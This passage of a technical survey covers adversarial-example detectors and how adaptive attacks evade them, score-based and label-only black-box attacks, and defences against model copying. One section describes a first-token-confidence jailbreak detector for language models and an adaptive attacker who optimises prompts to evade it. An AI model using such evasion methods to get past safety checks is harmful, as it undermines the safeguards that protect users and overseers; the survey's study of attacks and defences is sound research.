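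Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, also dropped the rule that the probabilities of the known classes must add up to one. Their OpenMax layer adds an "unknown" class to a trained network.

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances.
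3. For a new image, measure the distance to the averages of the few highest-scoring classes. The fitted distributions convert each distance into a probability that the image is an outlier.
4. Move a corresponding share of those classes' logits to the unknown class, then apply softmax to all the scores.

Under the final rule in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), the system rejects an image if the most probable class is the unknown class or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

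Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, and OpenMax revises only the top class. If the outlier probability is 0.05, the cat logit drops to 4.75, the unknown class gets a logit of 0.25, and "cat" still has the highest probability, at 92%. If the outlier probability is 0.9, the cat logit drops to 0.5, the unknown class gets a logit of 4.5, and "unknown" has the highest probability, at 90%.

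The distances in step 3 depend on dark knowledge. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks and whales. Many "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but get a confident answer, raise the logit for one class without raising those for related classes, so they lie far from the class average. For the same reason, OpenMax rejected a hammerhead photograph that an attack had altered so that the network labelled it "scuba diver".

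Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax would miss an attack that turned the hammerhead into a great white shark, because the two classes have similar patterns. They left adversarial images out of their experiments because the result would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they chose. They also argue that an attacker would have to reproduce plausible scores for the 999 other ImageNet classes, but this may not be very hard. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, describe an existing attack that alters an image until its hidden features resemble those of a chosen guide image. If the guide is a typical member of the target class, the logits should also follow that class's normal pattern.

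### Virtual classes that absorb probability

Label smoothing erases class similarities because it gives every wrong class the same probability. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes*, avoid this by moving the probability to $V$ extra classes that correspond to nothing:

$$\tilde y = \Big((1-\alpha)\,y,\;\; \underbrace{\tfrac{\alpha}{V},\dots,\tfrac{\alpha}{V}}_{V \text{ virtual classes}}\Big)$$

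With ten virtual classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the training label assigns 50% to the correct class, 5% to each virtual class and 0% to every other real class. The virtual classes get the same share for every image and are removed before the network makes a prediction. Because they are used only in training, a high score for them does not mean that the network has rejected the input.

The method preserved dark knowledge better than label smoothing. On CIFAR-100, students reached 78.61% accuracy when their teacher was trained with virtual classes, compared with 77.15% when it was trained with label smoothing and 76.47% with hard labels.

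Zhou and colleagues also used virtual classes in adversarial training. Standard AutoAttack targets nine classes, enough to cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10. With ten virtual classes added, some of those nine targets can be virtual, and pushing an image towards a virtual class does not help the attack. They therefore ran an extended version with 19 targets. The table gives robust accuracy for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

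| Training | Hard labels | Virtual classes, standard AutoAttack | Virtual classes, extended AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.88% | 54.72% | 53.16% |
| TRADES | 54.01% | 57.11% | 54.80% |
| AWP | 56.20% | 60.68% | 57.34% |

The extra targets removed more than half of the apparent gain in every row. Attacking only the ten real logits would be a more direct test, because only those logits affect the answer. The remaining gain of about one point is similar to what other soft labels add to adversarial training, and ordinary label smoothing reached 52.79% in the first row's setting.

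Virtual classes did help networks that had been trained with unrelated images to recognise unfamiliar ones, in tests where nobody had altered the images to evade detection. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, one such CIFAR-100 network without virtual classes wrongly flagged 34.4% of ordinary images, and adding virtual classes reduced this to about 30%.

### Attacks that include the detector

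An attacker who knows that the system rejects suspicious inputs can look for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the check. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) did this against ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them.

One of the detectors was a separate network with an output $D(x)$ that is positive when it judges an image adversarial. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier's logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into a single network with one more class:

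$$G_i(x) = z_i(x) \;\text{ for } i \le K, \qquad G_{K+1}(x) = \big(D(x)+1\big)\max_j z_j(x)$$

As long as the classifier's highest logit is positive, the extra class has the largest logit in $G$ exactly when the detector flags the input. The attacker can then run the ordinary C&W attack on $G$ and target a real class. If the attack succeeds, the classifier mislabels the image and the detector does not flag it.

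The table shows how much the detectors increased the average $\ell_2$ change that an attacker needed.

| Detector | Dataset | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector reading the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

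The detector in the first row resembles the outlier class in the revised version of defensive distillation. It detected 98.5% of C&W examples when the attacker did not know about it, but none when the attacker did.

The kernel density detector compares an image's features with those of training images in the predicted class, and rejects the image if too few are close. It made attacks noticeably harder on MNIST but failed even against attackers who didn't try to evade it on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than the originals.

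The dropout detector rejects an image if the network's outputs vary too much between passes with dropout switched on. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first combined attack. The attack failed because the detector calculates variation from softmax probabilities, which had also made poor attack losses on undefended networks. They then looked for images that many randomly thinned copies of the network all assigned to the target class, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large as usual, but still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

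They recommended that detection papers report how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of normal inputs. A detector with an overall accuracy of 60% could be useful if it never rejects normal inputs, or useless if it rejects many of them.

### Reverse cross-entropy

Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, kept the kernel density detector but changed the training to make it harder to evade. Their loss, reverse cross-entropy, uses a label $R$ with zero for the correct class and equal probability for all the others:

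$$L = -\sum_i R_i \log p_i, \qquad R_c = 0,\quad R_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \text{ for } i \neq c$$

This trains the network to give the correct class the lowest probability. Reversing the sign of every logit after training then makes the correct class the most probable. The wrong classes end up with nearly equal probabilities, as with guided complement entropy, and the correct class's probability can still approach 100%. Pang and colleagues expected this flattening on normal images to confine the images' features to a narrow region, which an attacker would find harder to enter.

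They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen normal image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen adversarial one. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares two scores on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Training | AUC, confidence | AUC, kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, smallest change | Cross-entropy | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| C&W, smallest change | Reverse cross-entropy | 99.6% | 98.2% |
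| C&W, high confidence | Cross-entropy | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| C&W, high confidence | Reverse cross-entropy | 0.2% | 91.8% |

Confidence detected the ordinary C&W attack almost perfectly, because that attack stops as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary. When the attack continued until the network was more than 99% confident, almost every adversarial image scored higher than the normal ones. A threshold on plain confidence therefore doesn't work against an attacker who knows about it.

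The attacks in the table were not designed to evade the detector. When Pang and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack against the kernel-density detector, the average change that the attacker needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.26 brightness levels with cross-entropy to 3.89 with reverse cross-entropy. They describe the resulting noise as visible to people, but both root-mean-square figures are below the usual budget, which lets an attacker change every pixel value by 8 levels. In 88% of cases, the altered image also had at least the median density of the training images. Reverse cross-entropy therefore forced the attacker to make larger changes on CIFAR-10 but did not stop the attack. It did better on MNIST, where only 23% of the altered images reached the median density.

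### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to answer confidently everywhere within the perturbation budget and does not constrain its answers beyond it. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) instead train the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. They hoped it would stay unconfident beyond the budget and under other kinds of attack.

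For an attacked image $x+\delta$, the label is a mixture of the hard label and the uniform distribution:

$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,y + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

With ten classes and $\rho = 10$, the value they used, the correct class gets 100% for an unaltered image, 41% when the change is a tenth of the budget and 10.1% when it is half. Half of each training batch consists of attacked images and half of unaltered ones, so the loss is

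$$L = \sum_{\text{attacked}} H\big(\tilde y,\,p(x+\delta)\big) + \sum_{\text{unaltered}} H\big(y,\,p(x)\big)$$

Unlike the usual attack, the one used during training looks for the change to the input that gives some wrong class the highest possible probability, since the network would reject a wrong answer with low confidence anyway.

Counting errors needs more care when the network can reject an input. A network that refused everything would never be wrong. Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the network accepts 99% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly, and define

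$$\text{robust error} = \frac{\text{images with an accepted but misclassified version}}{\text{images with at least one accepted version}}$$

where the versions of an image are all those within the budget, including the original. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, an attack finds an accepted and misclassified version of 360, and the network rejects every version of another 100. The robust error is then 360/900, or 40%. A stricter definition also counts the rejection of an unaltered image as an error, which gives at least 46%.

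The table gives robust error, so lower is better. Both methods trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.03, and both could reject inputs. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, calibrated | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
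| $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $\ell_2$, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| $\ell_1$, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| $\ell_0$, 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the calibrated network did slightly worse than the adversarially trained one under the attack used in training, but much better under the $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ attacks. Before any rejection, it misclassified 10.1% of unaltered images, compared with 16.6% for the adversarially trained network. When an attack started from random noise instead of a photograph, the calibrated network rejected every resulting image, while the adversarially trained one accepted 75%.

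The evaluation was unusually thorough, with seven kinds of attack and many restarts, but the $\ell_2$ figures cannot be right. In images of this size, changing every value by 0.03 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of only about 1.7. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 2 can therefore produce every image that the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can. The $\ell_2$ error should be about as high as the $\ell_\infty$ error or higher, but it is 10 points lower on SVHN and 16 points lower on CIFAR-10, so the $\ell_2$ attacks must have missed many adversarial examples.

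On SVHN, the most successful single attack run produced an error of 23.6% on Stutz and colleagues' network, while all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the errors were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that their network is harder to fool. It also means that single runs often failed on images that had adversarial versions, so further runs would probably find more. The gain on unseen attacks may be partly real, but the table overstates it.

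### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Layers before the output layer can also show that a prediction is uncertain. Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed, compares an input with the training data at every layer of the network. Papernot and Frosst describe how the method works.

1. Run the input through the network and record the output of each layer.
2. At each layer, find the $k$ training images with the most similar outputs, and note their labels.
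3. For each possible class, count how many of these neighbours have a different label.
4. Compare that count with the counts for a separate set of labelled images. The share of those images with a higher count is the class's score.
5. Predict the class with the highest score. This score is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose the method finds 75 neighbours at each of four layers, and 60 of the 300 are not cats. If only 3% of the labelled images had more than 60 neighbours with a different label from their own, "cat" has a credibility of 3%, and the system could refuse to answer.

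An adversarial image often resembles its true class in the early layers and the wrong class in the later ones, so its neighbours in different layers have different labels. On traffic signs altered with BIM, softmax confidence was above 90% for most images, although most of those answers were wrong, while credibility peaked at about 20%.

To defeat the method, an attacker must make the neighbours agree on the wrong class. The original study tried this by pushing the first layer's output towards that of a training image from the target class, expecting the later layers to follow. The attack succeeded, but many of the altered house numbers had become ambiguous to people too. Sitawarin and Wagner later built a stronger attack with a smooth approximation of the neighbour search. Papernot and Frosst reply that the resulting images still had low credibility, so a system with a threshold could reject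 them. The objection is fair, but it does not show how well an attack that optimised credibility directly would do. Papernot and Frosst do not claim that the network is robust.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection's advantage over correct classification is at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget. A detector is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either answers correctly or refuses. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never refuses and is robust at $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows.

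1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
2. If it refuses, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that image.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its answer is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the detector refuses, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

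$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so the detector's answer for $x'$ is correct as well.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If two code words differ in four bits, a receiver can notice up to three flipped bits but can correct only one.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified image within $\varepsilon/2$. If it accepted a wrong answer for some $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the point halfway between them would have the same wrong answer. That is impossible, because the halfway point lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is robust.

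Neither construction is practical for deep networks, because no efficient method can search every image within a given distance of another. This is the main weakness of the argument, since efficient detection could still be easier than efficient classification. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no additional training data, and that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. If so, a strong claim about detection should be as surprising as the equivalent claim about classification.

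He used this to check 14 published detectors. One claimed at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with at least 75% at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, and stronger attacks had already broken several of these detectors. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that ignored the detector. The factor of two fitted well where researchers had proved robustness instead of testing it. A certified detector achieved 37% at 8 brightness levels, and a certified classifier achieved 39% at 4.

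A claim can pass this check and still be wrong. The calibrated network's $\ell_2$ error of 52.2% on CIFAR-10 means roughly 48% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, which implies a classifier with 48% robust accuracy at a budget of 1. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35, so 48% at 1 would not have looked suspicious, even though the $\ell_\infty$ results contradict it.

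### Detecting jailbreaks from the first token

Language models also use softmax, to choose each token (a word or part of a word) from their vocabulary. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) use the model's confidence in the first token of its reply to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They found that models were often less confident when starting a reply to a jailbreak than when starting a reply to an ordinary prompt.

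One detector puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt, divides the logits by a temperature $T$, and flags the prompt if the highest probability is below a threshold. It doesn't require an extra run of the model. In one timing test, processing the prompts took 396 seconds with the detector and 394 without it.

Temperature can change which of two prompts gets the more confident reply, even though it never changes which token is most probable. Chen and colleagues give a three-token example.

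| Logits | Highest probability, $T=1$ | Highest probability, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 10, 8, 8 | 79% | 58% |

The second reply loses more confidence because its remaining probability is spread evenly over the other tokens. Chen and colleagues observed that jailbreaks tend to produce this more even spread, so a higher temperature separates them better from ordinary prompts. The detector uses the relative sizes of the probabilities below the highest one, which are largely unused when thresholding at $T=1$. Chen and colleagues chose the temperature for each model on training data, from values between 0 and 2.

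The table gives the AUC for jailbreaks that an automated search had produced, on three models with 7 billion parameters.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence alone | 87.4% | 16.2% | 65.9% |
| With temperature | 88.7% | 17.1% | 70.8% |
| With the added instruction | 94.4% | 78.6% | 84.5% |
| With both | 95.8% | 79.6% | 89.5% |

Temperature helped by 1 to 5 points, and the added instruction helped much more on every model. Without the instruction, Vicuna was usually more confident about jailbreaks than about ordinary prompts. The full detector's AUC on requests written in cipher ranged from 82% to 99% across six models. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how many jailbreaks the detector would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

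Chen and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who had the model's weights and optimised prompts to evade the detector as well. Against this attacker, the AUC on Vicuna fell from 79.6% to 47.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Prompts optimised the same way on Llama 2 and Guanaco transferred poorly, and the detector separated them from ordinary prompts with AUCs of 90.2% and 88.9%. Chen and colleagues suggest hiding the detection method from attackers. Secrecy might help a company that keeps its model's weights private, but it offers little protection for open-weight models, because an attacker can run this published method and optimise against it.

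## What soft outputs reveal to an attacker

If a service returns probabilities, the small values that help train a student model also help a black-box attacker. They show how close an altered image is to being misclassified, and the attacker can use them as soft labels to train an unauthorised copy of the model.

### Why probabilities save queries

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) divides black-box attacks that query their target into score-based attacks, which use the model's output probabilities, and label-only attacks, which use only the chosen class.

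A score-based attack usually starts from the original image, tries small changes and keeps those that reduce the margin. Suppose a change to the cat photograph raises the logit for "dog" by 0.1. The probability of "dog" rises from 4.7% to 5.2%, so the attacker knows that the change helped. A label-only attacker can't tell, because the label is "cat" before and after. Labels are informative only at the decision boundary, so label-only attacks tend to start from an image that the network already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

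In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked an ImageNet classifier, with a randomly chosen target class for each image. The median attack took 11,550 queries when they could see all the probabilities and 2.7 million when they could see only the top label. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that one commercial service then charged, those attacks would have cost about $28 and $6,500. Each estimate in the label-only attack took many queries because, to replace the missing score, they added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the target class came up.

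The gap between score-based and label-only attacks has since narrowed. *RoBIC* (2021) reports that label-only attacks went from about a million queries per image to under a thousand in the best cases. The gap also depends on how much the attacker may change the image. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues ran a score-based and a label-only attack on the same CIFAR-10 network, with 2,500 queries per image. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the score-based attack cut accuracy to 2.22%, while the label-only attack left it at 94.74%. Hiding the probabilities gave little protection with a budget of 2.5, where accuracy fell to 0.01% under the score-based attack and 10.38% under the label-only one.

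### Misleading an attack without changing any decision

Chen and colleagues wanted to keep returning scores but make them useless to an attacker. Their defence alters the logits after the network has made its decision. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the order within each interval. If $M$ is the true margin between the top two classes, the defence aims for a returned margin of

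$$M' = a - (M - a), \qquad a = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{M}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau$$

where $a$ is the middle of the interval. With $\tau = 6$, true margins of 5, 4 and 1 come back as 1, 2 and 5. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees it rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. A change that raises the true margin to 5.5 looks like progress, because the returned margin falls to 0.5. The returned margin stays positive, so the top class is always the network's real choice.

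The defence also corrects the network's overconfidence by searching for logits that give both the misleading margin and a top probability close to what temperature scaling would produce. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness levels. Square Attack is the score-based attack included in AutoAttack.

| | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Altered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
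| Accuracy, unaltered images | 94.78% | 87.02% | 94.84% |
| Accuracy, Square Attack, 100 queries | 39.38% | 78.30% | 81.36% |
| Accuracy, Square Attack, 2,500 queries | 0.09% | 67.44% | 80.59% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 3.52% | 11.00% | 2.46% |

The last two columns measure different things. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary, while altering the scores leaves it in place and only makes adversarial examples harder to find, much as gradient masking does.

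Chen and colleagues acknowledge that white-box, transferred and label-only attacks still succeed, and that AutoAttack would overstate the network's robust accuracy. They consider transferred and label-only attacks impractical or inefficient in practice. That is too optimistic, given the query counts in *RoBIC* and how well images made to fool an ordinary network transferred to the defended networks in earlier sections.

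A score-based attacker can also adapt if they suspect the defence is in use. When Chen and colleagues ran the attack in the opposite direction, keeping changes that raised the returned margin, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. When they replaced the reversed intervals with a smooth wave, accuracy started slightly lower, at 78.34%, but the reversed attack reduced it only to 76.41%.

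*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes a more effective attack on the wave version. The attack lowers the returned margin until progress stops, then raises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. With 2,500 queries per image on an ImageNet network, the wave version's accuracy was 41.5% under this attack, compared with 61.7% under the standard one. The original version's accuracy was 17.5%, compared with 79.9%.

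Fu and colleagues propose a replacement that splits each interval into narrow bands. The returned margin rises with the true one in half of the bands and falls in the other half, so an attacker can't rely on either direction for long. The same network kept at least 66.3% accuracy under all four attacks they tried. However, their rule maps almost every true margin to a different returned value, so an attacker who learned the rule's settings could calculate the true margin, which none of the four attacks does. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule also doesn't protect against label-only attacks.

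### Antidistillation sampling for language models

Copying a model from its outputs is distillation without the owner's consent. With a language model, the copier usually trains a student on text, including the reasoning that leads to a result. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tried to make this text less useful for training a student while keeping it useful to readers.

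Their method estimates, for every possible next token, whether learning it would make a student worse. The provider does not know which student the copier will train, so it uses a small proxy model with weights $\theta$. Let $\ell$ be the proxy's loss on some task, such as mathematics problems. If the proxy takes one training step on token $y$, its loss changes in proportion to

$$\Delta(y) = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) \big\rangle$$

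A positive value means that learning the token harms the proxy. Computing a separate gradient for each token in the vocabulary would take far too long. But an inner product with $\nabla \ell(\theta)$ is also the rate at which $\log p_\theta(y)$ changes when the weights move in that direction. With $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$ and a small step $h$,

$$\Delta(y) \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta + hg}(y) - \log p_\theta(y)}{h}$$

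The weights $\theta + hg$ belong to a copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at the task. The method therefore favours tokens that the worse copy finds more likely than the original does. Running both copies once gives the values for the whole vocabulary. The provider then samples each token from

$$p(y) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(y)\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the alteration.

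Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which also makes the teacher's text less useful for training a student. To push the student's accuracy on mathematics problems below its level before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still reached 70%. The student came from a different model family than the proxy, so the provider did not need to know which model the copier was training.

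These tests assumed a copier who trains on the text unchanged and then stops. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that the method loses most of its effect against a slightly more capable copier. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm to the student from low and mild settings disappears if the student is later trained with reinforcement learning. A strong setting does lasting harm but also ruins the teacher's answers. Much of the reported protection therefore depended on an attacker who doesn't adapt, as with many defences against adversarial examples.

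### Antidistillation sampling for classifiers

Someone copying a language model sees one sampled token at a time, but a classifier may return its whole probability vector. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, expected the method to work better on classifiers because the student would learn directly from every altered value. Their first attempt, which added $\lambda\Delta$ to the classifier's log-probabilities, failed.

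The service's model was overconfident. On the median CIFAR-10 image, the nine losing classes shared less than a millionth of the probability. Such nearly one-hot outputs contain little dark knowledge to steal or corrupt. Altering them weakly had no measurable effect on the service or the copier. A stronger alteration changed the top class for images with small margins and reduced the service's accuracy more than the copy's. At $\lambda = 0.5$ on CIFAR-100, the copy lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy and the service lost 12.2.

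Softening the outputs gives the defender more probability to alter in the losing classes, but it can also help the attacker. At $T=4$, with no other alteration, it raised the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.7 points because it exposed the dark knowledge, as in ordinary distillation. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the copy's accuracy by 1 point, which Ullah and Khojasteh attribute to that teacher's outputs containing little useful class structure. Softening also shrinks the margins, so the same alteration changes more of the answers. At $T=4$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the CIFAR-100 service lost 25.1 points of accuracy.

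Their solution, ADS-C, leaves the outputs unsoftened and limits the alteration separately for each image. Let $c$ be the class the network chooses. For every rival $j$ that the alteration helps, the margin shrinks by $\Delta_j - \Delta_c$ for each unit of $\lambda$. The largest safe strength is

$$\lambda(x) = \min\left(\lambda,\; \min_{j:\,\Delta_j > \Delta_c} \frac{(z_c - z_j) - m}{\Delta_j - \Delta_c}\right)$$

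or zero if the result is negative. The constant $m = 0.05$ is a small margin held in reserve. The chosen class therefore always stays on top, and the service's accuracy cannot change.

If the cat photograph again has logits of 5, 2 and 0, and $\Delta$ is 0 for cat, 4 for dog and 10 for truck, then dog would overtake cat at a strength of 0.75 and truck would overtake cat at 0.5. With the reserve, the limit is therefore 0.495. At that strength, the served probabilities change from 95% cat, 5% dog and 1% truck to 43% cat, 16% dog and 41% truck. The label is still right, but a student would learn that this cat looks much more like a truck than like a dog.

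The table compares copies trained on different outputs, with ADS-C at its strongest tested setting, $\lambda = 3$. The copiers had no true labels and queried the service once for each training image.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability outside the top class | 0.00008% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| Copy, original probabilities | 81.44% | 47.34% | 47.84% |
| Change if served at $T=4$ | −1.0 points | +4.7 points | +1.6 points |
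| Copy, ADS-C probabilities | 51.80% | 29.95% | 34.51% |
| Copy, top label only | 81.55% | 47.01% | – |

A copy trained on the altered probabilities scored 17.1 points lower than one trained on top labels for CIFAR-100, and 29.7 points lower for CIFAR-10. Repeating a query does not help the copier because the same image always gets the same altered answer. Ullah and Khojasteh did not test a copier who tries to estimate the alteration and subtract it.

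It is much simpler for the copier to discard the probabilities and keep the top label. ADS-C never changes that label, so it cannot affect this copier. The copier also loses almost nothing with these networks, since the original probabilities were 0.3 points better than labels on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Only a copier who does not know about the defence therefore suffers the large losses in the table. ADS-C would deny an informed copier something valuable only if the original outputs were soft enough to contain useful dark knowledge.

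To hurt an attacker who trains a copy of the model using only its labels, the service has to return wrong labels, which also hurts users. Ullah and Khojasteh tried this by lifting the limit on a tenth of the inputs. On CIFAR-100, the label-only copy's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 38.5%, and the service's own accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

### Distilled students and transfer attacks

An attacker can also use a copy as the substitute network in a transfer attack on the original model, but the substitute does not have to be a copy of the target. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) distilled two other networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, into small ResNet-18 students and used them to attack a GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10. One student switched teachers every four passes through the data, and another learned from both at once.

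| Network used to make the images | FGSM success | PGD success | Time for 10,000 PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 93% | 70 s |
| DenseNet-161 | 76% | 91% | 140 s |
| Both teachers, outputs averaged | 77% | 96% | 201 s |
| Student, alternating teachers | 86% | 95% | 33 s |
| Student, both teachers at once | 83% | 93% | 32 s |

After a single attack step, adversarial images made with the students transferred better than those made with the teachers. With PGD, the better student roughly matched the two teachers combined and was six times as fast, mainly because it is smaller. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the student's decision boundary resembles the target's near the image but not farther away.

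The experiment does not show that distillation caused the better transfer, because it has no ResNet-18 trained on hard labels for comparison. A small network might be a good stand-in for GoogLeNet even without distillation. Softening the labels by raising $T$ from 1 to 5 lowered the alternating student's PGD success from 95% to 85%, and every other student also did worse. The changes to the images were also large, with a root-mean-square size of about 25 brightness levels, three times the usual maximum of 8.

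### What a provider can return

Users need accurate probabilities to know when to distrust an answer, and so do systems that reject inputs when the model is uncertain. The same probabilities guide score-based attacks and may help an attacker train a better copy of the model, so a provider cannot supply accurate probabilities and also fully protect the model against both attacks and copying.

Returning only the label blocks score-based attacks and hides the dark knowledge, but users lose the confidence values, and attackers can still use label-only attacks and copy the model. A compromise is to return the top class with its probability. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, this raised the median number of queries an attack needed from 11,550 to 49,624, still far below the 2.7 million needed with labels alone. Users keep the confidence value, but the split of the remaining probability is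 hidden, so someone copying the model can't learn class similarities from a single answer.

Correcting a network's overconfidence usually means raising $T$, which can help an attacker copy the network, though it may help only slightly in practice. On CIFAR-100, a network that was right 71% of the time had a median confidence of 42% at $T=4$, so its outputs were softer than calibration would require. At $T=2$, the copy gained only 0.9 points.

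The method of Chen and colleagues alters the probabilities but keeps confidence accurate. It slows simple score-based attacks, but they did not design it to prevent copying. ADS-C distorts the probabilities for honest users as well as copiers, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to estimate risk. In the cat example, a user who rejects answers below 50% confidence would discard a correct one.

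Providers can also limit and monitor queries, which leaves the probabilities intact for ordinary users. Javaheri and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across related queries, because a single query seldom reveals the sender's purpose. Attackers can respond by spreading queries over many accounts. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a copying campaign against Anthropic's Claude models that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.
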